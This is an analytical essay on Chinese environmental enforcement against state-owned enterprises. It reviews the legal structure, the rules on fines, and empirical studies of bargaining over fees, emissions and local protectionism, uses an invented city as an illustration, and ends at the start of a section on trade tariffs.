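# Environmental enforcement against state-owned enterprises in China, and what it implies for state-led AI

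## How China regulates pollution and owns companies

Chinese regulators try to make state-owned enterprises, or state firms, obey the state's pollution rules. A state firm is a company that some level of the Chinese state owns or controls. State firms generate most of the country's electricity, refine most of its oil and make much of its steel, so they include many of its largest polluters. China has had a permanent environmental protection law since 1989, but for decades regulators applied it unevenly, partly in favour of state firms. Local officials shielded plants that brought their area jobs and tax revenue. Economic agencies in Beijing, which wanted output and profit, shielded the biggest national companies.

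Since 2015, Communist Party leaders have tried to override that protection by sending inspection teams from Beijing, usually for about a month at a time. Xinhua's *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections* (2026) announced the newest teams in October 2026. The record of these inspections is also relevant to AI, because the Chinese state owns, directs or funds part of the country's AI development, and safety rules for that work would have to bind the state's own companies and laboratories.

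### Beijing writes the rules and cities enforce them

China has five levels of government: central, provincial, city, county and township. The State Council, the national cabinet, heads the government, and each level has a Party committee that outranks the government at that level. The national environmental regulator is a ministry under the State Council, called the Ministry of Environmental Protection from 2008 and the Ministry of Ecology and Environment since 2018. Provinces, cities and counties have their own environmental offices.

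A 1,000-megawatt coal-fired power station on the edge of Linshan, an invented city, would face two limits on its pollution. The first is on the concentration of pollutants in its smoke. The environment ministry sets national discharge standards, and a province may tighten them or add standards for pollutants they leave out, but it may not relax them. Article 16 of the National People's Congress' *Environmental Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2014) set out this division, and Article 153 of the National People's Congress' *Ecological and Environmental Code* (2026), which has replaced that law, keeps it. The second limit is on the total amount of the main pollutants the station emits. The ministry and the national planning agency propose a national ceiling, the State Council approves it, and the provinces divide it up until a share reaches Linshan.

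Local authorities handle nearly everything from this point. The city's environmental authority, the local environmental bureau, issues the station's discharge permit, which spells out those limits and lasts five years. The inspectors who visit normally work for the same bureau. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Environmental Law 2025*, a guide for practising lawyers, that local enforcement teams do over 80% of daily enforcement. The ministry also has inspectors in six regional bureaus who can arrive unannounced, but they cannot watch every factory in China.

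The local bureau has two superiors. The bureau above it, and ultimately the ministry, tells it what the rules mean. For most of the period since the 1980s, though, the city or county government paid its staff, decided how many it could hire and chose its chief. A bureau chief in Linshan who wanted to fine the power station therefore answered to a mayor who preferred to keep it running.

Beijing has moved some of that control upwards. Under a reform that began in 2016, county bureaus became branches of the city bureau. The provincial bureau gained the main say over who runs the city bureau, though the city bureau is still a department of the city government. According to iChongqing, a news site in the city of Chongqing, the Code now gives the county branches express authority to enforce the law themselves. Article 128 still requires each government from the county level upwards to fund environmental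 protection from its own budget, in line with how Beijing divides spending duties.

The law provides remedies when a local bureau fails to act on violations, but they all depend on higher authorities finding out. If a bureau fails to impose a penalty that the law requires, the bureau above it may impose the penalty directly. Officials who cover up a violation, or who fail to order a closure that the law requires, face a demerit or demotion, or dismissal if the consequences are serious. In 2014 the National People's Congress also required the head of the offending office to resign in serious cases, but the matching article of the Code does not include this requirement.

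### Who owns the power station

Suppose that Linshan's station belongs to an invented group modelled on Huaneng, one of the country's big electricity generators. The station is then part of a central state firm, meaning one that Beijing supervises. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which the State Council set up in 2003, acts as owner of most such firms. It holds the state's stake in roughly a hundred industrial groups, including the oil company Sinopec and the mining and metals company Minmetals. SASAC behaves like a controlling shareholder. It approves large decisions, collects dividends and helps to appraise the people in charge, but it does not run power stations. There are typically several layers of company between SASAC and a station like Linshan's: the group in Beijing, a provincial subsidiary, and a local company that holds the station.

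Provinces and many cities have their own versions of SASAC, which own local state firms such as utilities, steelworks, mines and bus companies. If the province had built Linshan's station through its own energy company, the company's owner and the provincial environmental bureau would both answer to the provincial government. With a central state firm, if the group and the city environmental bureau have a dispute, their lowest common superior is the State Council in Beijing.

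State ownership also brings administrative rank, the grade that offices and officials hold in the state hierarchy, which affects who can give orders to whom. Official policy has long aimed to strip companies of rank, but executives of the largest central state firms still hold it. The simplified ladder below omits most deputy grades.

| Rank | Typical holders |
|---|---|
| Minister | The environment minister, the head of SASAC, a provincial governor |
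| Vice-minister | The chairs of about fifty of the largest central state firms |
| Bureau director | The mayor of an ordinary city, the head of a provincial environmental bureau |
| Division chief | The head of a county, the head of a city environmental bureau |
| Section chief | The head of a county environmental branch |

The station's manager ranks far below the group's chair but can call head office. The head of the city environmental bureau then has to deal with people several ranks higher, which is one reason city bureaus have found central state firms hard to discipline.

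### Who promotes whom

No official in this system can lose their job in a contested popular election, so their careers depend on how their superiors appraise them. The Party's personnel offices, called organisation departments, manage officials one level down, so the province decides the future of Linshan's mayor and the city decides the future of the county heads beneath it. Superiors set targets and score officials against them. For much of the reform era, growth, investment, tax revenue and public order weighed heavily in the scoring. The five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 added binding pollution targets.

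In 2014 the legislature, the National People's Congress, wrote the practice into law. It told governments to treat environmental targets as "an important basis" for judging lower governments and their leaders, and to publish the results. Article 27 of the National People's Congress' *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026) keeps the targets, appraisal and publication and adds a warning against "perfunctory compliance", but drops the phrase "an important basis". Neither law specifies how much a tonne of sulphur dioxide should count against a point of growth, and a mayor's behaviour depends on that weighting.

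Executives of central state firms go through a separate appraisal. SASAC scores them each year and over three-year terms, and their pay depends on the score. The Party's central organisation department fills the top posts at the fifty or so highest-ranking groups. The manager at Linshan is too junior for either body to deal with. The provincial subsidiary and the group decide on that manager's promotion, and the mayor and the city environmental bureau have no say in it. The subsidiary and the group want the same things from the station that SASAC wants from them.

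The bureau can affect a manager's career only by referring the case for discipline. Under Article 1069 of the Code, when a firm breaks the law, the responsible managers who count as public officials must be sanctioned as officials, in addition to whatever the firm pays. Managers of state firms generally count as public officials, so the clause covers them but not managers of private companies. The sanction has to come from someone in the manager's own chain of command or from a Party disciplinary body.

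### What pollution has cost a company

The oldest instrument is the pollution charge, a fee that factories owed for their discharges. It spread across the country in the early 1980s, at first covering discharges above the legal standard, and from 2003 it applied to discharges more generally. Local bureaus assessed and collected it. A factory that paid the charge and stayed within the standards was not breaking the law.

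Companies that broke the rules also paid fines, which were small before 2015. Jin and Tao (2015), lawyers writing for clients as the rules changed, describe an older law under which companies mostly got a warning or a fine and seldom had to suspend operations. *China Begins Enforcing Newly Amended Environmental Protection Law* (2016), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, puts the average cost of breaking the law at under 10% of the cost of cleaning up. The briefing does not explain how this was measured, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But even if the true figure were two or three times higher, paying the fine and continuing to pollute would still have been cheaper than cleaning up.

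The amended Environmental Protection Law, in force from January 2015, sought to change that calculation. Its main new feature was the daily fine. A bureau that catches a company discharging illegally fines it and orders it to stop. If the company refuses, the bureau may charge the original fine again for every day from the day after the order. The total has no limit, but the original fine must still fall within a legal range. Beveridge & Diamond's *Major Questions Remain for Implementation of China's Strengthened Environmental Protection Law* pointed out that the law left many crucial details to the Ministry of Environmental Protection. The ministry's 2014 rules on daily fines, *环境保护主管部门实施按日连续处罚办法*, supplied some of them. They list the offences that qualify, including discharges above the standard or the tonnage ceiling and discharges through hidden pipes.

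Suppose the Linshan station sells 2 billion yuan of electricity a year, the bureau fines it 500,000 yuan for exceeding the sulphur limit, and inspectors return twenty days after the order to find nothing changed. Daily fines add 10 million yuan, bringing the total to 10.5 million, or about two days of sales, which a manager would notice. If the inspectors never return, the station pays only the original 500,000 yuan, a little over two hours of sales. The strength of the daily fine therefore depends on the bureau's willingness to make the second visit.

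The 2015 law gave bureaus other powers that matter to a large company. They could seize equipment, order a plant to cut or suspend production, and refer managers to the police for up to fifteen days' detention for offences such as using hidden pipes or forging monitoring data. Early reports were favourable. Zheng (2016), in *Antipollution law gets a performance review*, reported an assessment in which at least 85% of the surveyed companies said they had stopped their excess emissions after a fine. The companies were describing their own behaviour, and the report appeared in a state newspaper. Zheng's count of 715 companies fined in 2015 presumably covers only the daily fines, and it is small for a country with China's industry.

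In January 2018, an environmental protection tax replaced the pollution charge. Polluters still pay for each unit they discharge, but the tax administration now collects the money instead of the local environmental bureau, and it checks the discharge figures against other departments' data. Provinces set the rates for air and water pollutants within a national range.

The Ecological and Environmental Code came into force on 15 August 2026. It has 1,242 articles, and CMS's *China introduces landmark Ecological and Environmental Code* (2026) lists the ten statutes it absorbs and repeals, including the Environmental Protection Law and the air pollution law. The environmental protection tax and daily fines remain. The Code itself now requires regulators to carry out follow-up inspections, but they can still choose whether to fine by the day. The National People's Congress set the fine for exceeding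 discharge standards at 100,000 to 1 million yuan. The Code also has new provisions on inspections from Beijing and a ban on falsifying monitoring data.

Part of the debate over the draft Code concerned excessive fines. Caixin's *Tackling China's Heavy-Handed Environmental Pollution Penalties* (2025) described a dispute among enforcers and legal scholars over heavy mandatory fines on small businesses and sole traders. Caixin's *China Revises Environmental Code to Correct Excessive Fines* (2025) reported that by that October legislators were revising the text in response. Article 1056 now exempts minor breaches from penalties if they cause no harm and the offender promptly corrects them, and it calls for heavier penalties on repeat offenders. Local authorities keep much of the discretion over cases between these two. In the month the Code took effect, one city environmental bureau posted a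 scale for setting fines, the *生态环境行政处罚裁量基准（试行）* (2026), that runs to more than 200 pages.

The Code seems to have made one penalty lighter for very large projects. *关于《中华人民共和国生态环境法典（草案）》的说明* (Li, 2026), the official explanation of the draft to the legislature, presented the new liability rules as raising some fines, and some did rise. But a company that started building without an approved environmental impact assessment used to owe between 1% and 5% of the project's total investment, according to *生态环境常见违法行为处罚金额表*, the Xinyang city government's table of common fines. The Code replaces the percentage with fixed sums, up to 10 million yuan in serious cases. If Linshan's station cost 4 billion yuan, the old fine would have been at least 40 million. For any project above 1 billion yuan, the new maximum is lower than the old minimum. The authorities can still stop construction and order the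 builder to restore the site, which may hurt more than either fine. Still, state firms, unlike small workshops, build many of the projects on that scale.

The rules for the heaviest sanction, permanent closure, have hardly changed since 2015. A local bureau can order Linshan's station to cut output or suspend production while it fixes its equipment. To close the station permanently, the bureau needs approval from a government with the authority to grant it. If that is the local government, it would lose the station's jobs and tax revenue if the station closed.

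## Whether state firms paid less and polluted more

A local regulator may be lenient with a power station whose owner outranks it, but the difference in rank doesn't prove leniency. Proof requires comparing state plants with private plants that polluted as much, and such comparisons are rarer than complaints about state firms.

The complaints usually merge three claims: that state firms pollute more, that authorities punish them less for the same breach, and that they are better at bargaining down what they owe. Each can be true without the others. Linshan's station may emit thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide, an acid gas from burning coal, because it is large, and still pay all its charges. A state refinery that is usually clean might escape a fine for the one month it breaks the limit. Economists have studied bargaining and emissions with data on hundreds or thousands of plants. They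 know much less about punishment, because public records include only the breaches that an authority found and published.

### What plants owed and what they paid

In the 1990s, local environmental bureaus calculated each plant's pollution charge from a national formula and then had to get the plant to pay it. *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (Wang, Mamingi and colleagues, 2003) examines this process in Zhenjiang, an industrial city of about 3 million people on the Yangtze. The bureau there lacked the power to collect the full charge, so it negotiated with plants. It had a reason to press them, because local authorities could keep 20% of the money. Paying could cost a plant less than the amount charged, because up to 80% could come back as a subsidy for pollution-control equipment.

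Wang and colleagues measured a plant's bargaining power by dividing the water pollution charge it paid in a year by the charge it should have paid under the national formula. A lower ratio meant the plant had bargained better.

To see the ratio at work, take an invented paper mill in Linshan. Wang and Wheeler (2005), in *Financial incentives and endogenous enforcement in China's pollution levy system*, set out the formula of the time. Leaving aside a small fixed amount, the charge for each pollutant was:

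charge = rate × volume of waste water × (concentration − limit) ÷ limit

Suppose the mill discharges 1 million tonnes of wastewater a year. Its organic pollution, which regulators measure by the oxygen needed to break it down, is 300 milligrams per litre against a limit of 100. The excess is twice the limit, so at a rate of 0.05 yuan the charge is 100,000 yuan. The water also carries 225 milligrams of suspended solids per litre against a limit of 150. That excess is half the limit, so at a rate of 0.03 yuan the charge is 15,000 yuan. Under the rules a plant owed only the largest of its charges, so the mill owes 100,000 yuan. If it pays 90,000, its ratio of payment to charge is 0.90. A neighbour that owes 20,000 yuan and pays all of it has a ratio of 1, although it has paid far less.

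The ratio misses any bargaining that happens before the bureau writes the bill. Wang and colleagues stress that the denominator comes from a formula and is not negotiable. But the formula uses pollutant concentrations that plants reported themselves, subject to checks by the bureau. If the mill persuades the bureau to record 200 milligrams of organic pollution instead of 300, the charge due halves to 50,000 yuan, and the mill can still score 1 by paying that amount in full.

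Wang and colleagues had records for 1993 to 1997, covering 640 plants in the last year. About a quarter of these were state firms, and most of the rest were collectives owned by townships, villages or groups of workers. On average, plants paid about 96% of what they owed, so the discounts were small. The researchers estimated how this share varied with ownership, holding constant factors including the plant's industry, its discharges relative to the limit, its spending on pollution control and the number of inspections. They did this twice, measuring discharges once by suspended solids and once by organic pollution.

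State plants paid a share 6 to 7 percentage points lower than private plants did, and collectives paid a share 8 to 12 points lower. Joint ventures also seemed to pay less, by 4 to 6 points, but that estimate was less certain. If a private owner of the Linshan mill would have paid 95,000 of the 100,000 yuan, a state owner would have paid about 88,000 to 89,000 and a collective between 83,000 and 87,000.

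Plants that had drawn complaints from residents, had an accident or clashed with their neighbours over pollution paid 5 to 7 percentage points more of their charges, about the size of the state discount. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a plant with a bad reputation has less bargaining power when it asks for leniency. Plants that spent a larger share of their costs on pollution control paid a smaller share of their charges, which looks like a bureau rewarding effort.

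The evidence on financial distress is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Wang and colleagues expected loss-making plants to say they couldn't afford the charges and to pay less, and the abstract reports that they did. In both versions of the estimates, profit per worker has the expected sign, but its effect is close to zero and not statistically significant. Wang and Wheeler later found that factories with higher output per worker, their stand-in for financial health, paid higher water charges, but found no such effect for air. Neither study establishes that bureaus went easy on struggling firms, though they may well have.

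A more serious weakness is that the comparison between state and private plants rests on roughly ten private plants, because state firms, collectives and joint ventures make up about 99% of the Zhenjiang sample. There may be even fewer in the final estimates, which use under 400 of the 1,953 yearly records. One reason for the drop is that the researchers controlled for the refund a plant had received the year before as a share of its charge, and a plant that paid nothing that year has no such share. Plants that had negotiated their way out of the whole charge are therefore excluded. If those were disproportionately state plants, the true gap was wider than 6 or 7 points. State plants paid a slightly larger share of their bills than collectives did, and that comparison rests on far more plants.

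Wang and Wheeler studied 3,000 of China's largest air and water polluters in 1993. They divided each factory's total charge by its total emissions, weighting each pollutant by its official rate, to find the price the factory actually paid per kilogram. A water polluter at the 90th percentile paid about 80 times as much per kilogram as one at the 10th. Much of that spread could have arisen without favours, because the formula charged more for pollution above the limit than below it, and limits varied from place to place.

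A high charge gives a factory a reason to cut its emissions, and high emissions raise the charge, so Wang and Wheeler used a standard two-stage method that replaces each of the two with a prediction from outside factors such as local income and education. They had expected state-owned factories to get a discount for both air and water pollution, but state ownership was associated with a lower price only for air and made no significant difference for water. Factories on a national priority list, which a national agency monitored, also paid less for water pollution. Wang and Wheeler suggested that a local bureau may have less power to collect from a plant outside its immediate jurisdiction.

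Here too there were few private firms to compare with. About 94% of the air polluters were state firms, so the 576 factories in the air estimate included only about 35 with any other kind of owner. Wang and Wheeler left out factories that paid no charge, because there was no price to calculate for them. This excluded factories that really were within their limits, but also any that had escaped payment entirely.

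By 2004 private firms were more common. Among unlisted firms that paid pollution charges that year, those with state owners paid less relative to their total assets, and the gap was smaller in more developed provinces. This is consistent with poorer provinces making concessions to protect jobs and growth, but it does not alone prove that state firms got a discount, because a firm can also pay less relative to its assets by polluting less.

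The early studies therefore give the bargaining claim only a little support. State plants seem to have paid somewhat less than private ones, but most of that comparison rests on a handful of private plants, and collectives paid as little as state plants or less. Even a modest discount could matter. Wang and Wheeler estimated that a 1% rise in the charge per kilogram cut water pollution by about 1.1% and air pollution by about 0.65%. At that rate, a state firm that got 10% off its air charge would emit about 7% more than at the full charge.

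### Whether they emitted more

State firms ran much of China's heavy industry, so they were bound to produce a large share of the pollution. It is harder to establish whether a state plant pollutes more than a private plant doing the same work.

The best evidence here comes from Jiang, Lin and Lin, in *The Determinants of Pollution Levels* (2014). They matched the environment ministry's data on important polluters with company accounts for 2006 and 2007, covering 1,882 firms in 116 cities. About 14% of their observations were state firms and 25% were private. They measured emission intensity, the pollution a firm discharges per yuan of sales, for sulphur dioxide, waste water and soot. They then compared firms by type of owner, controlling for industry, size, age, profits, exports and other traits.

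Private firms did not differ significantly from state firms on any of the three pollutants. Foreign-owned firms discharged about 38% less sulphur dioxide, 63% less waste water and 35% less soot per yuan of sales than state firms. Companies listed on a stock exchange also emitted less sulphur dioxide and waste water, but the difference for soot was not significant.

The sulphur dioxide gap between state and private firms depends heavily on whether the comparison controls for industry. Four industries (paper, chemicals, cement and other minerals, and electricity and heat) produced over 85% of the pollution in the sample but only 28% of the sales. Without controlling for industry, Jiang and colleagues found that private firms emitted about 56% less sulphur dioxide per yuan of sales than state firms. When they controlled for it, the gap shrank to about 12% and was no longer distinguishable from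 zero. Most of the gap thus came from what the firms made, which matters for judging whether state ownership makes firms careless.

The result for listed companies is also ambiguous, because Jiang and colleagues counted a company as state-owned only if it was unlisted. A listed power company controlled by state-owned Huaneng would count as listed, not state-owned. Some of the cleaner "listed" firms were therefore presumably state firms too. The gap may partly reflect investor scrutiny or better equipment in the subsidiaries that state groups chose to list.

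State firms were typically larger than private firms, which if anything favoured the state sector, because small firms polluted more for their sales. The smallest quarter of firms discharged about four times as much waste water per yuan of sales as the others, and about 29% more sulphur dioxide. Jiang and colleagues suggest that local governments more readily overlooked small firms' pollution. Replacing one big state paper mill with twenty small private ones might have increased pollution in the river. The paper's main estimates compare firms of equal size, so they leave out this difference between the sectors.

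Some evidence suggests that state plants were no dirtier than others. In a side calculation on the Zhenjiang data, Wang and colleagues found that state plants discharged less relative to the legal limits than collectives or private plants did. They called this result indicative and not definitive. The comparison with private plants again relies on very few of them, though the comparison with collectives relies on many more. Wang and Wheeler, with a much larger sample of big polluters, found no significant link between state ownership and emissions after accounting for charges, scale and industry. They had expected inefficient management to make state plants dirtier.

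Exceeding a discharge limit is closer to misconduct than emitting a lot, and the ministry's data included the discharges that firms reported above their limits. Among firms that reported each pollutant, about 8% had exceeded their limit for sulphur dioxide, 11% for soot and 19% for waste water. Jiang and colleagues analysed these excesses with two statistical methods. Foreign firms mostly did better than state firms, but private firms did better only for sulphur dioxide, and only under one method. Whoever owned them, plants had fewer excesses in cities where companies were more confident that their contracts and property rights were protected.

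All of these data come from the firms' own reports. Jiang and colleagues thought large-scale lying unlikely, because the ministry inspected these firms and penalised false reports. They also warned against reading their estimates as causal, because foreign investors may have bought into firms that were already clean or avoided places that were already heavily polluted. The results still describe the pattern of reported emissions well enough, but they only partly support the claim that state firms emit more for the same work, because state firms did worse than foreign ones but not clearly worse than domestic private ones.

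### Whether they responded to the targets of 2006

State and private firms could behave alike in an ordinary year but respond differently when Beijing demanded a change. The five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 provides a test because it tied local officials' careers to cutting sulphur dioxide. If state firms could ignore the resulting pressure from officials, their emissions should have fallen less than those of private firms.

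This expectation has a basis in the Hungarian economist János Kornai's theory of the "soft budget constraint", which describes a firm that expects the state to rescue it if it loses money. Such a firm has little reason to avoid costs, so a fine that would worry a private owner matters little to a manager whose losses a state bank will cover.

Maurel and Pernet (2020), in *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, tested whether a 2006 pollution policy worked less well in industries where state firms had a larger share of output, capital or jobs. In 1998 the State Council had placed 175 cities with bad acid rain or sulphur pollution in special control zones, and under the 2006 plan these cities were monitored more closely. Maurel and Pernet used sulphur dioxide data for 228 cities and 296 industries from 2002 to 2007. With a form of difference-in-differences, they compared the change after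 the end of 2005 in cities inside the zones with the change in cities outside them, and the change in the dirtiest quarter of industries with the change in the rest.

Maurel and Pernet's estimates imply that the policy cut emissions from the dirtiest industries in the zones by a quarter to a third where there were no state firms, and by less as the state's share grew. When they split the sample, they found a significant cut in industries dominated by private firms but not in those dominated by state firms.

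The policy was reported to be 42% less effective where the state was strong, but the underlying figures imply a more drastic difference. The 42% is the gap in the change in emissions between an industry where state firms produced about 1% of output and one where they produced 33%. That gap is larger than the whole estimated cut in emissions, which is about 30% on the same scale. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the policy stopped working once state firms produced about 23% of an industry's output, and that above that level emissions rose relative to the comparison group. This reversal probably reflects the limits of a straight-line model more than the behaviour of state firms.

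The timing of the cut is a bigger problem. The method requires emissions from the dirty industries in the zones to follow the same path as the comparison group's until 2006 and then fall relative to them. Maurel and Pernet estimated the gap for each year against 2002. Emissions from the dirty industries in the zones had already fallen by about 34% relative to the comparison group by 2003. The figure was also about 34% in 2005, and it was 37% in 2007. None of the estimates before 2006 is statistically significant, which Maurel and Pernet take as evidence that the groups were on the same path. But the estimates are imprecise and nearly as large before the policy as after it, so it is hard to see a drop starting in 2006 that state firms could have failed to share.

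In the journal version, also called *New evidence on the soft budget constraint* (2020), Maurel and Pernet compared cities instead of industries and used the size of each area's reduction target. Cities with a strong state presence did not cut their sulphur dioxide emissions, while in other cities the targets were associated with a fall of about 5%. Cities with a strong state presence had somewhat larger targets on average, about 0.124 million tonnes against 0.102 million, so smaller targets do not explain the result. Nor does average income, which was nearly the same in both groups.

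Both versions compare places or industries with many state firms to those with few, and neither follows individual firms. A city with many state firms may have older steelworks, a different mix of fuels or a mayor with other priorities, and its private firms may also have failed to cut emissions. State power stations may also have needed longer to install equipment, and the working paper's data stop at the end of 2007, two years into a five-year plan. By Maurel and Pernet's count, sulphur dioxide emissions across all the cities fell by 13% between 2006 and 2010, beating a target of 10%. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, electricity and heat produced 55% of the sulphur dioxide, and state firms generated most of the country's electricity. A national fall of that size would have been difficult without cuts at state power stations.

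The idea that state managers ignore costs also conflicts with how factories responded to pollution charges in 1993. More than nine in ten of the factories Wang and Wheeler studied were state firms, and they still polluted less when pollution cost more. Wang and Wheeler argued that state managers would ignore a rising charge only if they could run up losses with complete impunity, and saw no reason to believe they could. Kornai's theory may hold for the top firms, which are sure of rescue, but not for an ordinary state factory in the 1990s that had to find the money for its charges.

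### Why lists of violations cannot settle who was punished

The remaining claim is that authorities punished state firms less for the same breach. Public records of fines, suspensions and closures, sorted by owner, tend to be misleading evidence on this, because they include only breaches that an authority has found and published. Many breaches are never recorded. The share that is recorded depends on how often inspectors visit, what they can measure, and whether anyone wants the case on file.

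Suppose Linshan's province has 1,000 polluting plants, 100 state-owned and 900 private. In one year the authorities punish 60 breaches, 54 by private plants and 6 by state plants. Private plants account for 90% of the cases, but they are also 90% of the plants, so an even-handed regulator would produce this split if both groups broke the rules equally often. The 90% figure alone is therefore not evidence that the authorities persecute private business.

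But a regulator who favours state firms could produce the same record. The table shows two accounts of that year, each resulting in 6 recorded cases against state firms and 54 against private firms.

| | 100 state plants | 900 private plants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on record | 6 | 54 |
| Even-handed regulator: breaches that happened | 30 | 270 |
| Even-handed regulator: share punished | 20% | 20% |
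| Regulator who favours the state: breaches that happened | 60 | 270 |
| Regulator who favours the state: share punished | 10% | 20% |

In the second account, state plants break the rules twice as often but are half as likely to be punished each time, so the two effects cancel out. Telling the two accounts apart requires the number of actual breaches, which the record does not contain. Comparing cases with emissions does not help either, because a plant can emit a great deal without breaking its limits. Even if the 100 state plants produced half of the province's pollution, their 10% share of the cases would not show that they were punished too rarely.

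The bias can also make state firms look worse than they are. The ministry monitored large polluters directly, and many of them were state-owned. A state power station that inspectors visit ten times a year will have more recorded violations than a private brick kiln they have never visited, even if the kiln breaks the rules every day. A database of violations by central state firms has the same problem, because a long list may reflect either bad behaviour or close supervision.

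Closures are especially hard to interpret because the authorities often chose plants by type and size. In the sulphur control zones, they had to shut power stations with a capacity below 50,000 kilowatts and mines producing high-sulphur coal. By May 2001, according to figures Maurel and Pernet cite, these zones had closed 338 small power units and 784 production lines in small cement and glass plants, and 4,492 high-sulphur coal mines had stopped work. Small mines and cement works often belonged to villages or private owners. Such rules close few large state plants even if the officials applying them ignore ownership. Whether size-based rules are fair when the biggest polluters are mostly state-owned is a separate question.

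Reliable discharge figures would solve the problem, since a researcher could compare each plant's emissions with the penalties it received. But a firm's reported sulphur dioxide emissions often come from a calculation. For coal-fired power stations, the ministry's 2007 method multiplied the coal burned by its sulphur content and a fixed factor of 1.6, then subtracted the share that the plant's cleaning equipment removed. Suppose Linshan's station burns 1 million tonnes of coal containing 1% sulphur. It would emit 16,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide without cleaning, and 1,600 with equipment that removes 90%. If the operators switch the equipment off half the time to save money but still report 90% removal, the true figure is 8,800 tonnes. The station can be far over its limit with no violation on record, and a study that relied on its reported figures would count it as a clean plant that regulators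 had no reason to punish.

To test for unequal punishment, researchers would need an independent measure of each plant's emissions, such as readings from instruments that neither the firm nor the city controls, and a record of every inspection, including those that ended without a penalty. They could then check whether state and private plants that exceeded the same limit by the same amount were both fined. Choosing plants to inspect at random would also help, because state and private plants would then be equally likely to be caught.

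In the existing research, the Zhenjiang ratio comes closest to such a test because it compares what each plant paid with the known amount it owed, mostly for exceeding a limit. It cannot detect breaches that the plant hid or the bureau left off the bill. It also cannot show who obtained the discount. If a state plant pays 88% of its charge, its manager may be persuasive, the bureau may have given up asking for the full amount after years of refusals, or the mayor may have told the bureau chief to leave the plant alone.

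## Why local officials protected polluters

Mayors and county heads had reasons to protect polluting plants and the power to make the environmental bureau comply. This led to local protectionism, in which local officials shielded firms in their area from national rules. It covered private firms as well as state firms, so it can explain only part of any advantage state firms had.

### What officials gained and what they controlled

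Suppose a private cement works in one of Linshan's counties employs 800 people and pays the county 30 million yuan a year in tax. The city judges the county head on growth, which the plant's output raises, and on public order, which may suffer if the plant closes and its workers protest. Some officials also took bribes. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources*, a study of China's environmental bureaus by Zhu, Qiu and Liu, lists bribes alongside local growth among the rewards a polluting plant can bring.

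The county also escapes much of the harm. Suppose dust and sulphur from the works do 60 million yuan of damage a year, two-thirds of it in neighbouring counties downwind. The county collects 30 million yuan in tax and suffers 20 million in damage, so the county head has reason to keep the works running. The province, which has to count all the damage, would be better off if the works cleaned up or closed.

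For decades the county head could act on that preference, because the county government controlled the environmental bureau's money, hiring and choice of chief. *Organizing regulatory structure and local air quality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a press report that the government of Guzhen, a county in Anhui province, removed six environmental officials, including the chief, in May 2010. The officials had inspected a rubber factory three times in 20 days, which the government argued was bad for attracting investment.

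Beijing deliberately put local governments ahead of the national ministries in its early economic reforms, according to Kenneth Lieberthal, an American scholar of Chinese politics cited in Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight*.

A bureau under this kind of pressure rarely stops work altogether. Zhu and colleagues describe officials who keep investigating for show, without consequences for the polluter. The cement works might get a warning instead of a fine, or a smaller pollution charge than the formula required. Someone might also phone the day before a visit so the operators could switch on the dust filters. Researchers found the discounts in Zhenjiang because reduced charges show up in the accounts, but phone calls leave no such record.

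### Whether ambition raised pollution

If officials protect polluters to win promotion, pollution should rise when promotion becomes more likely. Jia tested this in *Pollution for Promotion* (2013) on the governors of 30 provinces between 1993 and 2010.

In Jia's model, a governor divides a budget between a cheap, dirty way of producing and a more expensive clean one. The governor's superiors cannot observe ability directly, so they infer it from economic output. They promote the governor if

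connections × estimated ability ≥ a fixed bar

A connected governor can therefore be promoted on a lower estimate of ability. Suppose estimated ability averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 15, and a governor without connections needs 130 for promotion. The chance of promotion is about 2%. If connections lower the requirement to 115, the chance is about 16%. If extra growth then makes both governors look one point abler, the unconnected governor's chance rises by about 0.4 percentage points and the connected governor's by about 1.7, because many more governors are close to 115 than to 130. The connected governor thus gains more from growth and from the cheap, polluting production that delivers it.

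Jia counted a governor as connected if a former colleague had joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party that decides on provincial leaders' promotions. Well-connected people may get posts in provinces that were already dirty or clean, so Jia compared pollution under the same governor before and after a reshuffle in Beijing created or removed a connection. Gaining a connection was associated with about 12% more organic pollution in industrial waste water. Sulphur dioxide rose by about 8%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Organic pollution per yuan of output rose by about 9%, so the extra pollution did not come from growth alone.

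Droughts provided another test, because provinces burn more coal when low rivers reduce hydropower. Jia found that a drought raised coal-fired generation by about 4%, and by about 9% under a connected governor. The published version, *Pollution for promotion* (Jia 2025), confirms the link between connections and pollution with satellite data as well as official figures.

Connections might raise pollution in other ways, for example by bringing a governor more money from Beijing or protection from punishment. Jia found no sign of such protection and argued that transfers from Beijing could not explain all the results. A more basic limit is that the estimates rest on the few governors who gained or lost a connection while in office. Governors also rank two levels above the county heads who pressured bureaus.

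Studies of cities also link pollution to local officials. *Land Use Supervision and Environmental Pollution* (2025) found that when closer supervision of land use left cities with less land for industry, fewer new firms opened, existing firms produced more, and pollution rose, especially where officials had stronger promotion incentives. Shen (2017), in a master's thesis at MIT, found that a city's sulphur dioxide emissions rose when a mayor with a background in industry took office and fell when one left. That may reflect the mayor's outlook or contacts as much as ambition.

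The recommended term for a local leader is five years, and superiors look most closely at results in the last year or two. *Environmental Political Business Cycles* found that local leaders relaxed enforcement in the years before they moved on, and that fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) rose.

The binding targets of 2006 changed what superiors rewarded. According to *Rethinking Local Governance and Accountability*, the conclusion of a book on local air pollution in China, sulphur dioxide and PM2.5 levels had both risen and fallen with how far a local leader was into the job. Once cutting sulphur dioxide became a target, the strictness of sulphur dioxide regulation varied with the leader's term instead. Satellite readings and official statistics both show the change, so false reporting alone cannot explain it.

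Officials thus seem to have responded to the targets, but mainly by cutting the pollutant that had one. PM2.5 had no such target at the time. The response was also uneven, since Maurel and Pernet found no cut in sulphur dioxide in cities with a strong state presence. Officials who need good figures may also try to improve the reported figures without cutting pollution. *Strategic capture* (2025) found that cities with leaders young enough for promotion gave contracts to the firms that ran their monitoring stations, after which reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not.

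### When tariffs threatened growth

In 2018 the United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods, from an average of 2.7% that January to 13.8% by the end of 2019. Officials in cities that exported the targeted goods had more reason to worry about growth. Economists could use the tariffs to test whether these officials relaxed environmental enforcement, because mayors had no influence over which products Washington chose.

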